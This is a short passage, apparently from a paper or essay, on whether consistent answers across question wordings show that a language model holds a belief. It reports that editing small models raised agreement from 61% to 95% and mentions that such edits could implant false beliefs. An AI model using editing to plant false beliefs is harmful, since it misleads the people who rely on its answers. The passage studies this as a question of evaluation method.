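Hase and colleagues showed that training can easily make a model's answers consistent. When they edited small models to correct individual wrong answers, agreement between the models' answers to different wordings of those questions rose from 61% to 95%. They acknowledge that the same methods could give a model false beliefs. Agreement between formats is therefore weaker evidence of belief when a model has been trained to give consistent answers. A better test would be a task outside the training, such as sorting a folder of photographs by species or deciding which ones to send to an albatross expert.
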